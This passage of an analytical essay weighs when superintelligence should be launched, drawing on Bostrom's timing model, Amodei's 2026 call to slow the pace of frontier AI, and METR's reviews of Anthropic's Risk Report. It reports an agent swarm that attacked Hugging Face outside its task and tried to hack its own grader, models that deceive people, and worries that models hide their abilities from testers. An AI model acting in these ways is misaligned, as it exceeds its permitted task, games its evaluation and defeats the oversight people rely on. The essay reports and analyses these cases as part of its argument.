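which is true for any x below about 97 percent. If life would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6 percent.

The result depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit on x would be 33 percent. Bostrom doesn't say that a 97 percent risk is acceptable. When a commenter read him that way, he answered that the simple model leaves out much that matters, including how the benefits are shared and whether a person's thousandth year is worth as much as her fortieth.

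### How long to wait

Most of the paper is about when to launch. Delaying the launch for safety research lowers the risk, but people die during the wait. In Bostrom's basic model, everyone has a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year before the launch, and safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk from AI each year.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent today and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year. Launching at once gives everyone an 80 percent chance of a very long life. After a year's wait, the launch is 82 percent likely to succeed, but only 97.5 percent of people are still alive to benefit, so the average chance is still about 80 percent (0.82 × 0.975). The best wait is 8.1 months.

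More generally, it pays to wait until the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (1/1,400), and k is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives 18.6 percent, and safety work lowers the risk from 20 percent to that level in about eight months.

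Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions, one on top of another.

| Assumption added | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8.1 months |
| Each later year of life counts 3 percent less than the one before | 2.6 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | Launch at once |
| Extra years matter less to someone who already has many | 1.1 years |

Discounting favours waiting because it reduces the value of the later centuries much more than the cost of dying soon. If life is better after the launch, people miss some of that improvement for as long as they wait, which favours launching sooner. The last assumption makes people more cautious, since they would be risking the years they have for years they value less.

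Faster safety progress doesn't always mean a shorter wait. If the starting risk is 50 percent in the basic model, the best wait is zero when safety work removes 1 percent of the risk a year, 9.4 years when it removes 10 percent, and 1.7 years when it removes 90 percent. Waiting achieves little in the first case and the work is soon done in the last. (One of Bostrom's published figures is wrong. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that a 95 percent risk with 1 percent progress calls for a wait of about 31 years, not 14.)

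The figure of 8.1 months is less exact than it looks. Waiting that long adds less than a year to a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Waiting three years would reduce life expectancy by about eight years, less than 1 percent, and would lower the risk of killing everyone from 18.6 to 14.6 percent. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The assumed death rate also matters a lot. If 2.5 percent of people died each year, that would be about 200 million deaths, more than three times the real number. Although the average person has about 40 years left, most of the deaths come towards the end of that time. With the real death rate of about 0.8 percent, rising slowly as people now alive grow older, the formula gives a best wait of roughly ten years. Someone can therefore care only about people now alive, accept the 1,400-year figure, and still want a long delay.

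The best launch date also differs among people now alive. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, a patient with a constant 6 percent annual chance of dying gains from an immediate launch at any risk below about 36 percent. A healthy teenager can wait much longer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, makes the best date earlier. He rejects the opposing view that someone who has lived seventy years has had a full life. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year in return for excellent health.

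### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom sums up his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have an AGI, then pause briefly before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help with their work. In his scenarios, the remaining risk then falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent a year for the next twelve months, before progress slows.

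In one scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20 percent, and safety work removes 5 percent of it a year until AGI arrives. If the five-year wait is fixed, the best pause between AGI's arrival and its launch is about nine months, and the risk at launch is roughly 9 percent. If developers could have AGI immediately, they should do so and pause for 1.3 years before launching it. The risk would be about one percentage point higher, but the launch would come four and a half years sooner.

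Hurrying adds only one point of risk if developers pause before launching. If they launched as soon as they had AGI, the risk would be 20 percent after the rapid approach and 15.5 percent after the five-year one, a difference of more than four points. The engineer can help with the rapid approach by choosing Speed, but she can't promise that anyone will pause. Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer uses up its own lead, because this needs no new law and ends when a rival catches up. But he says it is unclear who is leading, and that any lead is only a few months. If Speed makes the race tighter, the engineer could make a pause less likely by helping everyone reach AGI sooner.

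He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, for example in these ways.

- It comes too early, achieves nothing, and leaves people unwilling to pause later, when it would help.
- Work continues in secret, in less cooperative countries, or in military projects that the rules exempt.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively once the pause ends.
- Governments build a system of control to enforce it, and the world becomes more totalitarian.
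- A short pause turns into a permanent ban.

A commenter complained that several of these are failed pauses, which are not evidence against a successful one. That is true, but someone who campaigns for a pause has to consider how likely it is to fail.

### The critics and Bostrom's replies

Häggström had long admired Bostrom's work on existential risk but found the paper reckless. He calls the sentence that limits the argument to people now alive a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusion whenever someone objects. He also thinks Bostrom is wrong about what living people want. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

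In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit made a related objection, that people also want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to be understandable, and that a count of healthy years leaves all this out. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but regards it as one voice in a moral parliament and wants to know what it implies before combining it with others. He agreed that caring about one's children favours delay, but thought that caring about one's parents favours speed. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had put off. On the surgery comparison, he said one can work out a patient's odds and still leave the decision to her.

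Habryka called the person-affecting view, in the form the paper uses, "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that any earlier generation that followed it would have gambled humanity's whole future on a slim chance of its own immortality. Bostrom answered that governments usually decide on a much narrower basis than the view he analysed. They put little weight on people not yet conceived, and relatively little on living people in other countries, whom that view counts in full. Habryka pointed to rules about nuclear waste written with the coming centuries in mind. He thought that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if they all went on to live happily. This seems right, and it only requires people to care somewhat about whether humanity continues, not to value a future person as much as a living one.

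Another commenter compared two deals. In one, there is a 97 percent chance that everyone dies and a 3 percent chance that everyone lives for another 1,400 years. In the other, 97 percent of people are certain to die and the rest live for another 1,400 years. Average life expectancy is the same in both. Most people would find the second deal monstrous, but the survivors could have children, so anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the first is worse. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the expected results are equal. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as to unequal chances.

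Critics also thought he had neglected other ways to live longer, but the paper does consider them. He says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90 percent without AGI. He never estimates how likely this is, although it could change the best date more than most of the factors he models. In the comments he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far.

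### Whose lives count

The commenter who rebuilt the model also tested what happens if people care a little about future generations. With a 20 percent risk and 10 percent yearly progress, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live another 1,008 years.

Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival would wait even longer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching AI against the other risks that build up while people wait. Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger risks. If the other risks come to 0.1 percent a year and AI would end them, the best wait in the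 same case is about 29 years.

| What the decision-maker cares about | Best wait | Risk from AI at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive, at Bostrom's death rate | 8 months | 18.6% |
| People now alive, at the real death rate | about 10 years | about 7% |
| People now alive, who give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Humanity's long-run survival | 29 years | 0.9% |

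The third row uses Bostrom's death rate, and the wait would be longer with the real one. All four rows assume that safety work keeps removing a tenth of the risk every year, but nobody knows whether it would. At today's death rate, nearly two billion people would die during the 29-year wait in the last row. Their claims matter on a person-affecting view in a way that they did not in Bostrom's 2003 argument.

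Considering only the effect of Speed on preparation time, the choice of whose lives count matters for the engineer only within a limited range. If a year of preparation lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, shortening it is bad for both people now alive and humanity's survival. If it lowers the risk by less than about 0.1 points, which is the risk from other sources that a year of earlier AI would remove, shortening it is good for both. Only between these figures does shortening it help people now alive but lower humanity's chance of survival.

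A year's preparation is worth less than 0.1 points under function A and far more than 0.1 under function B. If it is worth more than 0.8 points under B, the engineer could disregard the distant future, adopt a person-affecting view, and still not know whether to take the job.

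## Late 2026: whether slowing down escapes the same doubt

If nobody can tell whether Speed is good or bad, the engineer might hope that the pause campaign is the safer choice. On 12 September 2026, she would have found some support from an unexpected source, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly, so that the people trying to prevent disasters could keep up.

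His first reason was that AI had been helping to build its own successors since about that summer, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and progress had become drastically faster. The second was his alarm at an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share models. The attack had nothing to do with the agents' task. Some of them sacrificed themselves for the group, and they tried to hack the system that graded their work. They did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

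He also knows that delay can do harm. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that someone can check whether it keeps its promises. One such evaluator is METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
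2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They will need help from governments, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei calls this pacing and says it doesn't mean halting. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to a car already going 65 miles an hour, or at least not an engine that nobody can turn off.

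Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have had a good use for the time. Studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Christiano defended the speed of earlier progress on much the same assumption, that time is worth more later, so someone can agree with both of them.

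### Who agreed and who objected

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, all posted that they agreed the pace needed to slow, though their posts didn't commit them to a particular pace. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators, welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, and said companies didn't have to wait for new laws before acting.

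In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had said that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown and that Musk would never agree to one. He also doubted that Anthropic was sincere about slowing down (Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Musk's post counts against Giansiracusa's prediction only if his company SpaceX, which had been increasing its AI spending, actually slows down.

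President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. His administration didn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed his one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntarily accepting outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled.

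Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had a different objection, which Willison (2026) quoted in June. Howard doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement, but he pointed out that a lab that did want to could stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. The frontier would then stay where it was, and no company would gain power over the rest. He complained that Anthropic was doing the opposite by using its top model for its own research while restricting what others could do with it.

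### What the companies have done

At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic had done in the meantime. The company had begun working with embedded evaluators and had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and that these staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

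Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so researchers without AI would make roughly half as much progress. Going 14 days without the newest model should therefore set the company back by no more than about 7 days, and probably less, because its staff can still use the previous model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by at most 30 to 45 days.

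Together, the two measures slow Anthropic by about seven weeks, whereas Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Unless Anthropic's rivals also slow down, the industry as a whole slows by less. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

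Congress could impose the same limits on everyone, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that legislation had largely stalled. Democratic leaders want a bill, and their party takes control of both houses in January.

### Slowing as the reverse of speeding

Suppose an act's only effect is to bring powerful AI a month closer, and this is worth +4 under the engineer's function A and −6 under B. An act whose only effect is to delay it by a month is then worth about −4 under A and +6 under B. Doubt about whether faster AI is good or bad therefore applies to slower AI too. Slowing down is robustly good, meaning good under every function in her representor, only if speeding up is robustly bad.

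They can escape the doubt only if slowing down does more than reverse a speed-up. Amodei's second step might do so. Speed scores well under function A mainly because it helps a careful company stay ahead, and if every leading company slows by the same amount, the careful one keeps its lead. The engineer might then value a coordinated slowdown at +1 under A and +5 under B. It would be better than staying at the railway under both functions, and so robustly good, unlike Speed or Slow.

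But the campaign can only make a coordinated slowdown more likely, and it may instead persuade the most careful company to slow down alone. If slowing down alone is worth −5 under A, and she gives coordination a one in three chance, the campaign is worth 1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 5 = −3 under A, the same as her original figure for Slow. The campaign's value under A is positive only if the chance of coordination is above five in six.

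The same reasoning applies to Amodei. His six-week delay is unilateral, and whether it does good depends partly on whether it makes a coordinated delay more likely. He argues that it does, because Anthropic recruits people by being more responsible than its competitors. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and he says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

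### Keeping the choice open

Slowing down might also differ from speeding up because it is easier to reverse. A company that holds back a model can release it next year, but it may be unable to recall one that has copied itself across the internet or whose weights anyone can download. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open while learning more.

Suppose a company thinks its new system is 92 percent likely to be safe. Releasing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −100 if it isn't.

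- If the company releases it now, the expected value is 9.2 − 8 = +1.2.
- If it waits a year at a cost of 1 and learns whether the system is safe, it will release only a safe one. The expected value is 9.2 − 1 = +8.2.
- If it waits a year and learns nothing, the expected value is 1.2 − 1 = +0.2.

The figures are invented, but they show that time is valuable here only because of what people learn. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, starts from the same point. Safety research takes time, and developers who don't allow enough time for it at each stage will build systems they can't make safe.

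This is an advantage over speed. It requires only that people a year from now will understand these systems better and still be free to act on what they know, not that anyone can predict the next million years. Critics of a slowdown mostly dispute that people will still have that freedom.

**Other developers don't wait.** Suppose a less careful rival might release a system during the year that is only 80 percent likely to be safe. That release is worth 8 − 20 = −12. If the chance that the rival releases is r, waiting is worth (1 − r) × 9.2 − 12r − 1, which is better than releasing now only if r is below about one third. A company a few months ahead of its competitors could easily believe r is higher than that. Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compares it to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left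 each side its deterrent. The comparison works if both sides slow down and can check on each other. He considers a speed limit on self-improvement the hardest agreement to reach with China, harder than shared testing before release or bans on uses such as making biological weapons.

**Progress may jump when a pause ends.** In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argued that a pause would build up an overhang of chips that developers could use as soon as it ended. She also thought that safety researchers learn mainly from working with the latest systems, and that they had made poor progress in the years before there were capable systems to study, a period she considered a kind of pause. In his remark about bacteria, Amodei concedes most of this second point for the past, but he and Belrose would disagree about whether today's models are good enough to learn from.

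A delay of a few weeks creates hardly any overhang, but a long one might create a great deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July plan for a verified slowdown by the United States and China that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Unless the two countries also limit the supply of chips, the last years of that decade could be dangerous in the way Belrose described.

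**Controls may outlast their purpose.** Bostrom's warning about lasting systems of control points to a conflict within the argument from option value, because the better a pause is enforced, the less sure anyone can be that it is temporary. A pause that any company can abandon is easy to reverse, but it restrains nobody for long. To stop developers from cheating for a decade, inspectors would need access to every large data centre in every major country, and the officials in charge would then have both the power and a motive to keep the system going.

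Delay is irreversible for people who die waiting for a cure, as Amodei's father did. In the example, the harm from waiting includes their loss, and anyone who takes a person-affecting view would set it much higher than 1.

**Later decision-makers may not choose better.** DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness also applies to delay. Someone who leaves a decision to others in the future must expect them to have found the considerations that matter and to act on them. Delay also affects who those people will be, which the person delaying can foresee only roughly. DiGiovanni had raised much the same objection to Vinding's advice to build up resources for later. The objection is strongest for decisions about the whole future and weaker for narrow questions, such as whether a particular model hides its abilities. Testers can expect to know more about that in six months, and the company that asked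 will still be there to use the answer.

### Would a later date lead to a better future?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026) is a rough note, mainly about where people should direct their efforts, but its appendix is one of the few attempts to put numbers on whether waiting helps. It gives estimates for AI research becoming fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and covers how likely a near-best future is in each case if AI itself doesn't take over. Two researchers, Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities for the following century. Each probability assumes that humanity has succeeded at everything in the rows above it.

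| Mia's estimate / Will's estimate | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a great war or engineered pandemic | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good enough values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and manage to trade with those who disagree | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
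| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

(Forethought gives 0.14 and 0.043 for 2045, but these are the figures that result from multiplying its own estimates.)

Both think 2035 is better than 2027. With more time, governments would have grown used to weaker AI, researchers would understand the problem better, and AI would probably improve less suddenly once it took over its own development. A small group would then find it harder to seize power. Both also think 2045 is worse than 2035. By then China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and they expect a Chinese lead to concentrate power more. The world would also have spent more years exposed to war and engineered diseases before superintelligence could help prevent them.

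If the gain between 2027 and 2035 were spread evenly across those years, each year of delay would make the future about 3 percent better by Mia's estimates and 6 percent better by Will's. After 2035, each year of delay would make it about 5 or 6 percent worse. A delay of a year or two before 2035 would therefore improve the future by between 3 and 12 percent, not counting any change in the risk of an AI takeover. Forethought thinks that risk is also lower if AI takes longer to arrive, which makes a delay from 2027 to 2035 look even better.

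For the move from 2035 to 2045, the two effects conflict. Mia's figures fall by a factor of 1.75, so the chance of avoiding a takeover would have to rise by the same factor to compensate. If that chance is already above 57 percent in 2035, it can't rise that much without exceeding 100 percent. On Will's figures, the limit is 62 percent. Someone who accepts these estimates and thinks humanity will probably avoid an AI takeover in 2035 should therefore not want to wait until 2045.

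The engineer has good reason to be careful about applying them to Slow. Forethought compares worlds in which AI happens to arrive at different times. A later arrival is better partly because it suggests that AI is hard to improve, in which case it would also advance more slowly once it can do its own research. But campaigners who delay AI don't make it harder to improve. They would gain the extra years of preparation without the full slowdown in takeoff, and by Belrose's argument takeoff might even be faster.

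The two researchers trust the numbers less than the framework. They had expected longer timelines to be better and were surprised by how much the prospect of Chinese leadership mattered. They say they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had used a slightly different model or made the estimates on another day. A representor that reflected this uncertainty would contain functions on which even a short delay makes the future worse.

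### What protects people now

The safety tests of 2026 give more direct evidence about the next year or two. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. Its first claim was that the models were probably not hiding strong abilities from testers. It also listed ways it could be wrong, including that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

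In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

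This is the strongest evidence reviewed here that speeding up AI is bad. If limited ability is the main protection, every gain in ability removes some of it, and developing the next model sooner means safeguards have to work sooner. The evidence is limited, though, because Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's own internal report. They also examined only one company's models, so they couldn't say whether a less careful rival would reach the same level soon afterwards. A supporter of Speed can accept all their findings and still prefer that Anthropic reach that level first.

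In November METR examined a different danger, with much greater access to the company's data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of automated research. This shifts the judgment in the same direction, though by less, because it suggests that a company can cross its own warning threshold without noticing, so what looks like a year to prepare may turn out to be less.

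### Can AI do the safety research?

A speed-up would do less harm if stronger models sped up safety research as much as they sped up everything else. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested part of this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). AI agents at Anthropic worked as alignment researchers on small open models and reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers.

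The result makes past progress look better, since weaker models presumably couldn't have done this. The case for going faster now is less clear. If the next generation is even better at safety research, that is a reason to want it sooner. But if current models can already do useful safety work, a month at the current level produces more of it than a month did in 2023, so speeding up loses more. I think the two effects roughly offset each other, and neither is large, because the agents were fixing known faults in small models, which is much easier than fixing a frontier model that hides its faults.

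Judging which research is worth doing is a different skill. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for humans and 50 percent for guessing. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score at least 60 percent about one time in 25, and a score that high is more likely by luck when it is the best of several models. Sarah Wang reran the test in November in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two newer models scored close to chance and a third scored below it.

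These results are moderate evidence that a speed-up would be bad. They count against the hope that safety research will keep up by itself as models improve, because the newer models were no better at this part of the research. But there were too few pairs to rule out that later models will gain the ability.

How much the two skills matter depends on the share of safety research that needs judgment. Suppose AI does the measurable part ten times as fast, while judgment stays at human speed. If judgment makes up half the work, a project that took 100 days now takes 5 + 50 = 55 days, so safety research goes 1.8 times as fast. If it makes up a quarter, the project takes 7.5 + 25 = 32.5 days, about three times as fast. Capabilities at Anthropic were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. For safety research to match a full doubling, judgment could make up no more than about 44 percent of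 the work.

That share will probably rise as AI takes over the rest. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, people had already identified the ten failures and learned to measure them, so the agents could try a method, check the score and try again. Somebody still has to identify failures that aren't yet known.
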